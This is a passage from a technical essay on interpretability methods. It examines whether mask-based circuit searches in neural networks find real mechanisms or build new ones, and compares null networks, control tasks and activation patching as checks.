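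The measurement has a weakness of its own. A circuit in the shuffled network can get closer to the trained model without performing induction at all. Suppose the trained model gives the right next word a probability of 60%, and the shuffled network, being confidently wrong, gives it one in a million. Removing the edges that cause the false confidence might leave a network that gives every word in a 50,000-word vocabulary an equal chance. For the right word, the contribution to the KL divergence is

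$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{10^{-6}}\approx 8.0\quad\text{before, and}\quad 0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{2\times10^{-5}}\approx 6.2\quad\text{after.}$$

The divergence has fallen, but the network's answers are now no better than chance. To distinguish this from real construction, a researcher can also measure accuracy, or compare the circuit to the same network with every component switched off.

Shuffling also leaves some learned structure in place. Permuting the queries and keys independently leaves an average of one head per layer with a matching pair of query and key matrices, whatever the number of heads. That head still computes a learned attention pattern, although it probably passes on the wrong information. Running the search on several different shuffles would show how much this matters.

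### A null network for removing the circuit

A score comparison tests only the units that the mask keeps. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) also measured the effect of removing those units from the network, and they ran both measurements on random networks.

They wanted to know whether networks divide a task into parts. In one task, a network sees four images, each containing two shapes, and must pick the odd one out. Three images follow a rule, such as "one shape is inside the other and touching it". The network turns each image into a vector and chooses the image whose vector is least similar to the others. It could recognise the rule with separate detectors for "inside" and "touching", or with a single detector for the combination.

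After training a network on the full rule, Lepori and colleagues froze it and trained a mask over its weights for one half of the rule, for example "inside" regardless of touching. They then tested the masked network on a target set, where the odd image broke only the "inside" half of the rule, and on another set, where it broke only the "touching" half. They repeated both tests with the mask inverted, which removes the chosen weights and keeps the rest.

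If the network has a separate "inside" detector and the mask has found it, the masked network should do better on the target set than on the other set. With the chosen weights removed, the network should do worse on the target set but still handle the other one. If the network has only a detector for the combination, it should do about equally well on the two sets in both tests.

The masks were trained by continuous sparsification, which multiplies each weight by σ(βs), where s is a trainable number, and raises β during training until the sigmoid is almost a step function. The method uses no random gates. The experiments covered three rules for images and two kinds of grammatical agreement for text. The image networks were a ResNet50 and a wider version of it, and the text network was a small BERT with four layers. A vision transformer was also tried, but it never learned the tasks.

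As a control, Lepori and colleagues trained masks in the same way on random networks, and the resulting masked networks could also handle the target half of the rule but not the other half. On ResNet50, the gap between the two sets of examples did not differ significantly between trained and random networks in any of the six cases. On BERT, it differed significantly in three of the four cases. So a masked network's ability to perform one subtask and not another doesn't by itself show that the trained network keeps the subtasks separate.

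Removing the chosen weights from the random ResNet50s, however, reduced accuracy to chance on both sets. After the same removal, the random BERTs often still did well on the target set and badly on the other, the opposite of what a network with separate parts should do. Lepori and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. They conclude that their main results reflect mechanisms inside the trained models.

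The table shows their results for two tests on the gap that remains after removing the chosen weights. One compares the gap in trained networks with zero, and the other compares it with the gap in random networks. Each number is a χ² statistic, and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level.

| Network and rule | Mask trained for | Trained gap against zero | Trained gap against random networks |
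|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, inside and touching | Inside | 1.42 | 2.44 |
| | Touching | 0.94 | 1.17 |
| ResNet50, inside and number of shapes | Inside | 29.20 | 29.20 |
| | Number | 21.73 | 48.95 |
| ResNet50, touching and number of shapes | Touching | 40.26 | 57.47 |
| | Number | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| BERT, subject and verb agree | Subject | 14.72 | 19.17 |
| | Verb | 1.70 | 70.08 |
| BERT, pronoun and earlier noun agree | Pronoun | 5.60 | 122.64 |
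| | Noun | 17.83 | 17.87 |

Three of the six ResNet50 cases and none of the four BERT cases are statistically indistinguishable from random networks. Those three are also the ones where the trained gap doesn't differ significantly from zero, so the comparison with random networks exposed no failures that weren't already apparent from the trained networks alone.

The BERT verb result is more misleading. The gap in the trained networks differs widely from the gap in the random networks, but it isn't significantly different from zero. The difference must come largely from the random networks, where removing the weights moved the gap in the wrong direction. A difference from a null network is encouraging only if the trained network also shows the expected effect.

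The statistics also rest on very few networks. Lepori and colleagues trained three models for each image rule, and one of the ResNet50s failed to learn its task. They were right to group the results by model, but such methods tend to understate uncertainty when there are only a few groups, so the very large values in the table warrant some caution.

Selective damage means that a network loses one ability and keeps another. A more basic problem with using random networks to check for it is that they have no abilities to keep, so the collapse to chance in the random ResNet50s was almost guaranteed. The selective damage in the trained networks is stronger evidence for separate parts, because a mask that had only constructed its ability could be deleted from a trained network without affecting either half of the rule.

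### Whether to retune the search for the null network

Mask searches have many settings, and the best ones for a trained network may be poor for a random network. Lepori and colleagues reused the trained network's settings on the random network to make the results as comparable as possible. This shows only what the same search would have returned if the network had learned nothing, not how well a mask could do on the random network with settings that suited it.

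Lepori's settings show how much this can matter. For each trained model and each half of a rule, they tried 24 combinations of learning rate, starting value and the layer at which masking began. Among the combinations whose masked network reached 90% accuracy, they picked the one that caused the largest selective damage on validation examples, which is also the effect they reported. The trained networks therefore had 24 chances to show the effect, compared with one for the random networks.

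Suppose the settings make no difference and every run's selective damage is drawn at random from the same distribution. The best of 24 runs will then beat a single null run 24 times out of 25. It will beat all of 19 null runs with probability 24/43, or about 56%, when that probability should be only 5% in a fair comparison. Lepori and colleagues avoided most of this luck by selecting on validation examples and training new masks for the results. But if some settings do produce more selective damage than others, the trained networks still had an advantage.

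The choice of which stages to mask probably put the random networks at a direct disadvantage. In 16 of the 18 combinations of ResNet50 model and subtask, the best search masked only the later stages of the network. A trained network's early stages already supply useful features, so leaving them unmasked does little harm. In a random network, the early stages supply random features, which the mask could not change.

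The fairest approach treats tuning as part of the search. If the researcher tried 24 settings on the trained network and kept the best by some criterion, each null network should get the same 24 settings and the same criterion. This takes a lot of compute for large weight masks. Lepori's whole tuning procedure took about 2,448 GPU-hours, or 24 for each model and subtask, so tuning 19 null networks for one subtask would take another 456. With less compute, it is better to tune a few nulls fully than to run many with settings chosen on the trained network. Another option is to fix all settings on a different task before comparing the trained network with the nulls, so that neither gets any tuning.

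To find out whether a mask can construct the behaviour at all, a researcher should tune the search for the null network alone. This measures the most the search could build, which is the number needed to assess a claim that a mask couldn't have constructed its circuit.

### Turning null runs into a p-value

One reset network shows roughly what to expect, but its score could be unusually low by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a test that takes account of this. The researcher runs the whole search on B null networks, scores each result in the same way as the trained one, and computes

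$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of null runs scoring at least as well as the trained network}}{B+1}$$

If training made no difference to the search, the trained network's result would be one more draw from the same distribution as the B null results. It would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking, so its chance of coming first would be 1/(B + 1). With 19 null runs, p is 1/20, or 0.05, if none does as well as the trained network, and 3/20, or 0.15, if two do.

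The test is valid for any number of null runs, but the number of runs limits how small p can get. With a single reset network, p can't fall below 0.5, however large the gap in scores. With 100 null runs, it can reach 0.0099. If a researcher tests ten circuits and wants an overall error rate of 5%, the Bonferroni correction requires a p of 0.005 or less for each circuit, which takes at least 199 null runs per circuit. Several masks trained on the same null network don't count as separate null runs, because they share its weights.

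The paper applies the test to probes instead of masks. In the first experiment, probes read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations, averaged over the words. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly reinitialised BERTs, although the later layers showed a trend in that direction. The probes' success therefore wasn't evidence that BERT represents sentiment. The comparison used only 1,000 sentences, though, so it doesn't show that BERT fails to represent it.

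The second experiment looked for part-of-speech information. Only BERT's middle layers scored significantly higher than random networks, and the margin was much smaller than over a baseline that always guesses the most common tag. The token vectors already carry much of this information, and it remains after they pass through random layers. The same effect gave Cao and colleagues a high tagging score on a random encoder.

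In the third, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations that their names produced in Pythia-160m, a small language model. The null networks kept their learned embeddings, and only the later blocks were random. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random blocks reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained blocks increased it slightly. The finding held up, since the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the nulls by the final layers, but most of the information was already in the embeddings.

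The same test works for masks, ranking the scores of masked networks at a fixed size. Probes take little compute to train, but each null run of a mask search takes as much as the original search. This is still practical for small models. Cao and colleagues needed about half an hour to fine-tune BERT on an old graphics card, and their mask training ran for the same number of passes over the data, so 19 null runs would take roughly ten hours.

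### What a good or bad score on the null network shows

If the search succeeds on a random network, it can construct the behaviour, and a high score on the trained network no longer counts as evidence of discovery. This doesn't prove that the mask on the trained network is a construction, because a trained network may contain a real mechanism that is easier to find than to replace. For the same reason, Conmy and colleagues go a little too far when they argue that a method which finds a circuit in a network without the behaviour will probably invent components in ordinary networks too.

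If the search fails on a random network, that doesn't show that the mask on the trained network discovered an existing mechanism. Besides any mechanism for the behaviour, a trained network has other learned features that a random one lacks, and a mask can combine them in ways the network never does.

In the three-unit pronoun model, units A and C both detect the gender of a name, and unit B cancels A, so only C affects the answer. If we redraw all the weights at random, none of the units responds to gender and the search fails, so the trained model passes the test with as small a p-value as we like. But the search may have returned A, which the intact model never uses. The control can't distinguish A from C because randomising the weights destroys both.

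Redrawing only unit C gives a more useful null:

| Network | Score for a female name without a mask | Best mask with one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | +2 | +2, from A or C |
| All three units redrawn | about 0 | about 0 |
| Only C redrawn | about 0 | +2, from A |

The search succeeds on the last network even though that network can't do the task. This shows that the search can build the behaviour from the features that remain. The test on the fully random network did not show this.

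The same procedure could work in a real model. A researcher who suspects that a circuit depends on one block can redraw that block's weights, check that the unmasked network has lost the behaviour, and run the search again. If the search succeeds, the rest of the network has learned enough for a mask to construct the behaviour. The check is needed because models sometimes have backup heads that take over when others fail. If the behaviour survives the reset, the network has a second mechanism, and a search that finds it would be discovering that mechanism rather than constructing one.

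An early checkpoint can also provide a network that has the learned features but lacks the behaviour. None of Cao, Conmy or Lepori used one. This approach depends partly on luck, because the model must have learned the relevant features before it learned to use them. It also requires that the developers saved checkpoints during training.

How useful a null network is depends on how likely a search that constructs mechanisms is to succeed on it. For masks over individual weights, a fully random network is a strong test, because supermask searches can build a great deal from random weights. For masks over GPT-2's 144 heads, it is nearly useless, because switching random heads on and off is unlikely to produce a sentence with the right name. Almost any search would fail on the random network and so pass the test, whether or not the circuit it found in the trained network was real.

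## Asking a trained network for a task it does not perform

Even if a mask search fails on a reset network, it might still build a circuit from the features of the trained one. A researcher can test this by running the search on the trained network with the same inputs, but with correct answers that follow a rule the network has never followed. If the search finds a circuit for that rule, it has constructed one.

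### Masks as a way of training

In *Piggyback*, Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik (2018) wanted to add tasks to an image network without storing a new copy of its weights for each one. They gave every weight in VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet, a trainable number. A weight stayed on if its number was above a threshold. All the numbers started above the threshold, so training began from the full network. The loss rewarded correct answers and had no penalty for keeping more weights. Each task also got a new final layer, trained in the ordinary way.

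They compared this with training only the final layer, and with fine-tuning the whole network. The table gives error rates, so lower is better.

| New task | Final layer only | Mask and final layer | Fine-tuning | Weights the mask switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 kinds of bird | 36.49% | 20.99% | 21.30% | 14.09% |
| 196 models of car | 54.66% | 11.87% | 12.49% | 17.03% |
| 102 kinds of flower | 20.01% | 7.19% | 7.35% | 4.51% |
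| Paintings by 195 artists | 49.53% | 29.91% | 29.84% | 34.14% |
| 250 kinds of sketched object | 58.53% | 22.70% | 23.54% | 27.23% |

On cars, the mask removed more than three quarters of the errors the final layer made alone, and it matched retraining all the weights. On two deeper networks, it fell about two points short of fine-tuning. VGG-16 had no output for painters' names, so the mask can't have discovered a mechanism for naming them and must have made one from features the network had learned for other purposes.

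Mallya and colleagues also tried a ResNet-50 with random weights. With learned masks, this network misclassified 78% of the cars, compared with 10% for the same architecture with ImageNet weights. A researcher who used only the random network as a control would have concluded that the search can't build a car classifier, but it could on the trained network. ImageNet includes some cars, though, so the task wasn't entirely new to that network.

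Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*, found the same for language. They masked individual weights in BERT and two related models on eleven tasks. The new output layer kept its random starting values and had its own mask, so training only turned weights on or off. On BERT, masking came within about 0.7 points of fine-tuning on every task. The worst result was on RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, where masking reached 69.2% and fine-tuning 78.2% on the task with the fewest examples.

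They also plotted the vectors that BERT computes for film reviews. Positive and negative reviews overlapped in the original model but were almost separate in the masked network. Such plots distort distances, so this is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the scores. The mask seems to have changed what the network computed about each review, whereas a probe would only have read out information that was already there.

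Cao and colleagues cite both papers and say that they aim instead to reveal what a model already captures. But the procedures are close. Zhao's team and Cao's team both trained masks on BERT for part-of-speech tagging and named-entity recognition. Zhao's team presented the masks as an efficient way to adapt BERT to new tasks, while Cao's team presented them as evidence about what BERT had encoded. Cao's search did add a size penalty and switch whole neurons, but we still can't tell from a high score which description is right.

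A mask can even improve on the model it starts from. In *Boosting Large Language Models with Mask Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models until more training made them worse, then froze the weights and trained masks on the same data. For the 8-billion-weight version of LLaMA 3.1, the score rose from 59.6 to 65.6 on an instruction-following test and from 51.0 to 53.5 on a coding test, but by only half a point in school mathematics. Random masks lowered all three scores. A masked network that beats its intact model must be computing something differently, so researchers should be wary of a circuit that outperforms its model.

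These results apply only partly to circuit searches, because the masks leave most of the network running, while a circuit search ends with nearly all of it switched off. Mallya's masks switched off between 5% and 34% of the weights. When Zhao and colleagues started from masks that removed 95% of the weights at random, performance was poor on all four tasks they tried. Circuit searches therefore need to be tested separately.

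### Control tasks for probes

Researchers who train probes met this problem earlier. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the model and how much the probe learns by itself. Their answer was to give the same probe an arbitrary task. For part-of-speech tagging, they drew one of the 45 tags at random for each word in the vocabulary, with the same frequencies as the real tags, and the word kept that tag wherever it appeared. Inputs and possible outputs stayed the same, but the only way to succeed was to memorise the tag of every word. They defined

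$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model that predates BERT:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes do about equally well on the real task, but the second can learn almost any labelling of the words, so its score of 97.3 is weak evidence about ELMo. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the way to check a probe.

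Selectivity also separated a trained network from an untrained one more clearly than accuracy did. Linear probes scored 96.6 on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 on an untrained network fed with ELMo's word vectors, which alone suggests that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. Selectivity, however, was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the untrained network mostly identified individual words, while probes on the second layer relied on something else.

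*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) showed that a trained model's features can make a control task learnable, even though its labels are random. Hewitt and Liang had assumed that only the probe itself could learn such a task, since the model can't have encoded random labels. Li, Cotterell and Sachan trained a prefix, a set of vectors placed before the input, that gets GPT-2 itself to output the tag. This method learned the random tags with 74.48% accuracy, which made it the least selective of the three they compared. On a GPT-2 with random weights, its accuracy on the same tags was 7.66%, barely better than always guessing the most common tag.

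So prompting looked like the best of the three methods on the random network, because it could learn hardly anything there, and the worst on the control task. A mask is more like the prefix than like a probe, since it also changes how the network runs. Li's finding is a flaw in the control task when it is used for probes, but it is the reason to use a control task for masks, because the researcher wants to know what the search can build from this particular network's features.

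In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) applied control tasks to distributed alignment search (DAS), which, like mask training, optimises a frozen model's output. DAS trains a direction in the model's activations. Copying the value along that direction from one sentence into another should make the model answer as if it had read the first, for instance with "are" instead of "is". For the control, they kept the two classes of sentence but replaced the answers with "dog" and "give".

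On the largest model, DAS shifted the log odds towards the other answer by 9.95 on the real tasks, and a direction taken from a linear probe shifted them by 3.42. After correction for the control tasks, DAS scored 2.48 and the probe scored 3.79. Most of DAS's original lead came from training on the model's output, whereas the probe was trained only on sentence labels. After the correction, the probe scored higher than DAS in six of the nine models.

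### The nonsense pronoun task

Drori ran this kind of control on learned masks while replicating Gao and colleagues' pruning method. The altered task kept the usual prompts, such as "when leo was at the park,". The right continuation became "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, which no sensible language model would predict. The loss covered the whole vocabulary, so a circuit had to make the nonsense word more likely than every other word, including the pronoun.

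The search succeeded with about 30 nodes, reaching a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% on the nonsense word. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

The difference in size is some evidence of discovery, and Drori found it somewhat reassuring. If the search could build any rule as easily as any other, the two circuits should be about the same size. The circuit for the real task was a third the size of the other, presumably because the model's weights already connect gender to "he" and "she". In one of Drori's pronoun circuits, two value units produced nearly all of the effect. One raised the score of "she" and lowered that of "he" after female names, and the other did the reverse. A circuit for the nonsense task can use the same gender detectors but needs another route from them to "is" and "when", which probably accounts for many of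 the extra nodes.

But the gap shows only that the weights contain a short route from names to pronouns, not that the intact model relies on it. In the toy pronoun model, unit A has such a route too, but unit B cancels it.

A circuit of 30 nodes did a task that the model never does, with over 95% accuracy, so small size and high accuracy together don't show that a model performs a task. Counting bits would not have revealed the problem either. Choosing two output words from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 31 bits, and a mask that keeps 30 nodes out of 100,000 can carry about 390. Most likely, the model has a gender feature, which it needs for pronouns, and a mask can connect this feature to other words. Drori tried only one pair of words, so it would be an extrapolation to say that a mask can connect the feature to any output. The search also used zero ablation, and Drori did not repeat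 the nonsense task with a stricter replacement.

Selectivity as originally defined would be misleading here. Both circuits are more than 95% accurate, so the difference in accuracy is close to zero, which would suggest that the search can find a circuit for any task. A mask search trades accuracy against size, so the comparison has to include both.

### Building a useful control task

The arbitrary rule determines what the control measures. For the pronoun task, with its five male and five female names, there are at least three options:

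| Control | Right answer | What the search has to build |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped answers | "he" after a female name, "she" after a male one | The usual link, reversed |
| New answers | "is" or "when", depending on gender | A link from gender to unrelated words |
| Shuffled names | "she" after five names picked at random, "he" after the rest | A way to tell individual names apart |

Drori's and Arora's tasks are of the second kind, and Hewitt and Liang's random tags are closest to the third. Shuffling usually makes gender a weak predictor of the answer. Of the 252 ways to pick five of the ten names, 200 mix three names of one gender with two of the other, and in those cases gender predicts the answer only 60% of the time. If the search succeeds anyway, it can do more than reuse a feature the model already has.

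All three controls are probably harder than the real task, which inflates the gap in circuit size. With swapped answers, for example, the search has to overturn a strong preference in the model. Controls can also be too easy. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that Hewitt and Liang's random tags remove all ambiguity, because a word like "run" gets the same tag whether it is a noun or a verb. A lookup table then solves the control, and its score mostly reflects how many test words appeared in training. If the real task depends on context, the control should too. On the indirect object task, a researcher could ask for the name that appears twice instead of the one that appears once, which keeps the same prompts, answer words and need to compare names. Fine-tuning a copy of the network on each task gives a rough check, since equally difficult tasks should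 take about the same number of steps to learn.

The unmasked network must fail the control task. If the search also trains an output layer, the researcher should first train that layer on the unmasked network, as Mallya and colleagues did. On their flower task, training only the final layer gave 80% accuracy, so the mask can account for only about 13 points of the masked network's 93%.

The mask search for the nonsense task should use the same loss, replacement values and number of steps as the search for the real task. A loss that compares only the two candidate answers would make the nonsense task much easier. As with a reset network, the search should also be tuned separately for the control, with the same effort as for the real task, because settings chosen for another task will give circuits that are larger than necessary.

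Drori's counts of 10 and 30 nodes apply to one level of loss, and the ratio could be quite different at 0.15, the usual target of Gao and colleagues. Plotting loss against circuit size for the real task and the control shows whether the gap holds at every level, and whether the control levels off at a loss that no circuit gets below. Several controls are better than one, because a single arbitrary rule may happen to be easy. Shuffling the names works well for this, since the real division by gender is one of the 252 possible divisions. If the real task needs a smaller circuit than each of 19 random divisions does, the ranking test used for reset networks gives a p-value of 0.05. That would be evidence that the network treats gender as special, but not that it uses that particular circuit.

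### What each outcome allows

| Result on the control task | What the researcher can conclude about the real circuit |
|---|---|
| Succeeds with a circuit of the same size | Its score and size are no evidence that the model performs the task this way |
| Succeeds, but only with a larger circuit | Its small size is evidence that the weights favour the real rule, provided the two tasks are equally hard |
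| Fails at every size | The search can't attach this network to an arbitrary rule, so the real circuit depends on something the network learned for that task or a related one |
| Succeeds with a smaller circuit | The control is too easy, or the real task is hard for reasons unrelated to the mechanism, and a better-matched control is needed |

In the second case, the control also gives a threshold for circuit size. On Drori's figures, the search can build a 30-node circuit for a nonsense rule, so a pronoun circuit is notably small only if it has well under 30 nodes.

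Even with the third outcome, a learned mask may still construct a new mechanism. Suppose a researcher runs the swapped-answer control on the three-unit pronoun model, so that a female name should now give a negative score. The eight possible masks all give a female name a score of 0, +2 or +4, so the search fails at every mask size, which is the best possible result for a control. The same search can still return unit A on the real task.

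## Comparing the masked network with the intact model

Reset networks and control tasks measure how much a search can construct, but they don't test the circuit it returned, so a search can do well on both and still return unit A. Discovery is a claim about what the kept units do in the intact model, so the most direct evidence comes from measuring them as that model runs. It makes sense to start with the quickest measurements, because a circuit that fails those may not be worth the time the others take.

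### What each kept unit does with and without the mask

The researcher runs the same prompts through the intact model and the masked network and saves each kept unit's activation at every word. For an attention head, this includes its attention weight on each earlier word. The check takes two passes over the prompts and no training.

The sizes of the activations will differ even for a faithful circuit unless the researcher freezes the normalisation scales. What should match is the information that a unit carries at the word where a later unit reads it. Drori's replication gives four cases in which this did not match, including the attention head and the question detector from earlier sections:

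| Kept unit | In the masked network | In the intact model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head, one-name pronoun circuit | Weights every word equally | Attends from the last word to the name |
| Layer 0 node, two-name pronoun circuit | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Layer 1 attention output node, two-name pronoun circuit | At the end of the prompt, positive if the first name is female and negative if it is male | At the end of the prompt, does not depend on the first name |
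| Layer 1 MLP output node, punctuation circuit | Negative on questions, about zero elsewhere | At the end of the sentence, does not predict whether it is a question |

The two output nodes are the clearest failures. In the masked network, the attention output node lowers the score of "him" when the first name is female. In the intact model, its value at that point doesn't depend on the first name, so it can't pass information about that name to later units. The same reasoning applies to the question detector. The mask constructed the roles that a reader of the circuit would assign to these two nodes.

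The layer 0 node is a milder case. Suppose its value is 0 for male names and −1 for female names in the masked network, but +1 for male names and 0 for female names in the intact model. Male names score one point higher in both, so the node still carries gender, and the correlation between the two runs is perfect. Removing units that always wrote about the same amount could cause this kind of constant shift. Whether the shift matters depends on what reads the node. A unit that adds the node to its total gets the same signal plus a constant, but a unit that treats negative values as zero gets a gender signal in the intact model and none in the masked network. Both the correlation and the actual values are therefore worth reporting.

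Drori chose these nodes as examples, so they don't show how often a mask changes a unit's role. A researcher could easily count the kept units whose role stays the same, though, and publish their share.

Mismatched activations can show that a unit's role is new, but matching activations are much weaker evidence because they don't show that the intact model relies on the unit. In the toy model, unit A writes the same values with or without the mask, even though B cancels them in the intact model.

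A stricter test checks the claimed role inside the intact model. Gao and colleagues did this for an attention head in their circuit for closing a quoted string. The head's query seemed to take the same value everywhere, so they fixed it at a constant in the full model and ran the model on ordinary code. The loss per token rose by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero, so the constant preserved about four fifths of what the query contributes. Describing the query as constant is therefore roughly right for the intact model, on ordinary code as well as on the task's prompts.

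Causal scrubbing extends this idea to a whole circuit. Swapping values that the explanation treats as equivalent must preserve the network's behavior, and so must giving the units it calls irrelevant any values they take on ordinary text. Gao and colleagues report that their circuits meet the first requirement only on some tasks, and that the second was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. They don't claim that the circuits are fully faithful by this standard. Few circuits would be, so the test is more useful for comparing circuits than for accepting or rejecting one.

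### Whether activation patching picks out the same units

Activation patching measures whether a unit matters while the rest of the network is running, so it reveals effects that recorded activations don't show. In the toy model, patching A changes nothing, but patching C flips the answer.

The simplest way to compare a mask with patching is to count the units they share. Suppose a mask keeps 30 units of 1,000. The researcher patches every unit in the intact model, one at a time, and lists the 30 with the largest effects. Two unrelated lists of that length would share about one unit on average, and four or more only about 1% of the time. An overlap of 15 is therefore far more than chance would produce, but half of the units in each list are still missing from the other.

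A count treats all disagreements alike, and some are much more worrying than others. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, used a more informative comparison. Their edge masks give a removed edge its value from a matched prompt. For each edge *e* in a finished circuit *C* of the model *M*, they computed two numbers:

$$m_e=\mathrm{KL}(M\,\|\,M\setminus e)\qquad\text{and}\qquad c_e=\mathrm{KL}(M\,\|\,C\setminus e)$$

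The first number, *m*, is how far the model's output moves when the model loses the edge. The second, *c*, is how far the circuit's output is from the model's after the circuit loses the edge. In the toy model, with removed units set to zero, the circuit that keeps only C has an *m* and a *c* of 0.33. The circuit that keeps only A has an *m* of 0 and a *c* of 0.33. A constructed mechanism shows up on this plot as a unit that matters a lot to the circuit but not at all to the model.

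Bhaskar and colleagues plotted one circuit for each of four tasks on GPT-2 small, and the two numbers rose together almost in a straight line. Every edge that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit. Some edges that were unimportant to the model had a small effect in the circuit, but part of that effect is only apparent, because *c* includes the distance between the circuit and the model before any edge was removed. No edge was like unit A, with a large effect in the circuit and none in the model.

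This is good evidence for those four circuits, and better evidence than their outputs alone. But it covers only the edges in each circuit, so it can't show what the mask left out. Bhaskar and colleagues still advise checking anything learned from a circuit on the full model, whichever method found the circuit.

### When patching itself misleads

A unit can do real work in the intact model and show no effect when patched, if another unit takes over as soon as the first one fails. Wang's backup heads and the Hydra effect, both described earlier, are examples. Suppose unit M writes 2g, where g is +1 for a female name and −1 for a male one, and unit K stays silent unless M's signal is missing, in which case K writes 2g instead. The table compares removing M with removing A from the original toy model, for a female name:

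| Unit removed | Score before | Score after | Later unit's output before | Later unit's output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, which does the work (K is the later unit) | +2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| A, which B cancels (B is the later unit) | +2 | +2 | −2 | 0 |

M and A have the same patching score, and both look unimportant by it. Yet a mask that keeps M has discovered a mechanism, while a mask that keeps A has constructed one. The last two columns distinguish the two cases. In the intact model, M supplies the whole answer and K contributes nothing, whereas B already cancels A. So when patching a kept unit has no effect, the next step is to check what the units after it write in the normal run before concluding that the mask created its role.

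The opposite error is also possible, and patching can produce an effect through a route that the model doesn't use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, for patching that overwrites one direction in a layer's activations instead of a whole unit. A direction is a fixed combination of neurons. Three neurons are enough to show the problem:

- P is +1 for a female name and −1 for a male one, but no later unit reads it.
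- Q is always 0, but the output would add twice its value to the score for "she".
- R is +1 for a female name and −1 for a male one, and the output adds it to the score.

The score is 2Q + R, and Q is 0 for every name, so the score normally depends only on R. Now take the direction in which P and Q increase by equal amounts. For a female name, (P, Q) is (1, 0), and its component along that direction is (0.5, 0.5). For a male name, the component is (−0.5, −0.5). Replacing the female component with the male one changes (1, 0) to (0, −1), and the score becomes 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1, the same as for a male name. The direction combines P, which doesn't affect the score, with Q, which never varies in the unpatched model, so the patch works by giving Q a value it never normally takes. A researcher who judged the patch by its score would wrongly conclude that this direction stores gender.

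In a reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, since intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They attributed the cases that Makelov and colleagues saw in practice to how the directions were trained and evaluated. The two sides agree on the patch's effect but disagree about whether that effect makes the direction a bad explanation.

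For masks, the risk of this illusion depends on the units being masked. In the example, patching whole neurons gives the right result, since P and Q have no effect and R flips the answer. A mask over heads, edges or neurons therefore doesn't have this particular problem, but a mask over learned directions can, and so can distributed alignment search. Bhaskar and colleagues mention the illusion as a more general warning that a circuit can match a model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes them.

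How the researcher removes a unit also affects which units appear important. For example, in Drori's top-20 check, described earlier, the circuits were missing many of the nodes that ablation ranked as most important, but Drori doubted the ranking because the missing nodes often seemed to act like constants. This happened under both zero and mean ablation.

Patching, which gives each node its value from a matched prompt, would remove nodes that behave like constants from the list. Such a node has nearly the same value for "mia" as for "leo", so swapping the two values changes almost nothing. But patching also leaves in place whatever else the two prompts share. Gao and colleagues point out that in their set-or-string task, the two prompts in each pair use the same variable name, while different pairs use different names. Patching therefore ignores the part of the model that copies the variable's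 name to the end of the prompt, although the model can't do the task without it. In their early experiments, patching easily gave good scores, but they found the resulting circuits unsatisfying.

Ablation therefore lists too many units, and patching between matched prompts lists too few. If a unit the mask keeps is on neither list, and no backup unit explains its absence, it is probably part of a mechanism the mask constructed. If a unit on both lists is missing from the circuit, the circuit is probably incomplete.

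### Removing the circuit and leaving the rest

The checks so far test one unit at a time. The researcher can also ablate all the kept units together and leave the rest of the model running. If the intact model relies on the circuit, it should then lose the behaviour.

In the toy model, this test accepts C alone and rejects A alone, just as the similar term in DiscoGP's loss does.

Gao and colleagues ran the test on their sparse models, and task performance dropped sharply. Removing larger circuits hurt the model slightly more. They used the result to defend mean ablation, arguing that pushing a network outside its usual range should hurt performance much more often than it helps, so a circuit that works under mean ablation is unlikely to owe its score to the ablation. This argument is reasonable for a circuit specified in advance but weaker for a trained mask, because the search tries many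 masks and keeps the ones for which the disturbance happened to help.

Removing the circuit is less prone to this problem than keeping only the circuit, since ablating 30 nodes out of thousands leaves the inputs to later layers close to normal. The main model in the preprint *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) has the architecture of GPT-2 small, with about 46,000 components if we count each neuron and each channel of each attention head. Removing 13 components that mattered for a prediction changed the predicted word, while removing 13 random components did not. So when a small removal destroys a behaviour, general damage is an unlikely explanation.

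Oskin also tested the reverse, keeping 8 components at the position where the model makes its prediction and zeroing every other component there. The model still produced the same word, whereas keeping 8 random components never produced it on any of the 115 predictions tested. Instead of training a mask, Oskin ranked the components by how much each one added to the predicted word's score in the normal run, counting contributions against the word as negative. The ranking therefore could not select components for working together when most of the network was switched off, which makes the result better evidence of discovery than the same score would be for a learned mask. However, the result is limited to single predictions, and all the earlier positions in the text ran normally, so much of the computation could have happened there.

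The removal test has three weaknesses when the circuit comes from a mask search:

- A circuit can pass because of only some of its units. In the toy model, a mask that keeps A and C passes, since removing both leaves a score of 0, and A is still not part of the mechanism. Units that the whole model depends on can also carry a circuit through the test.
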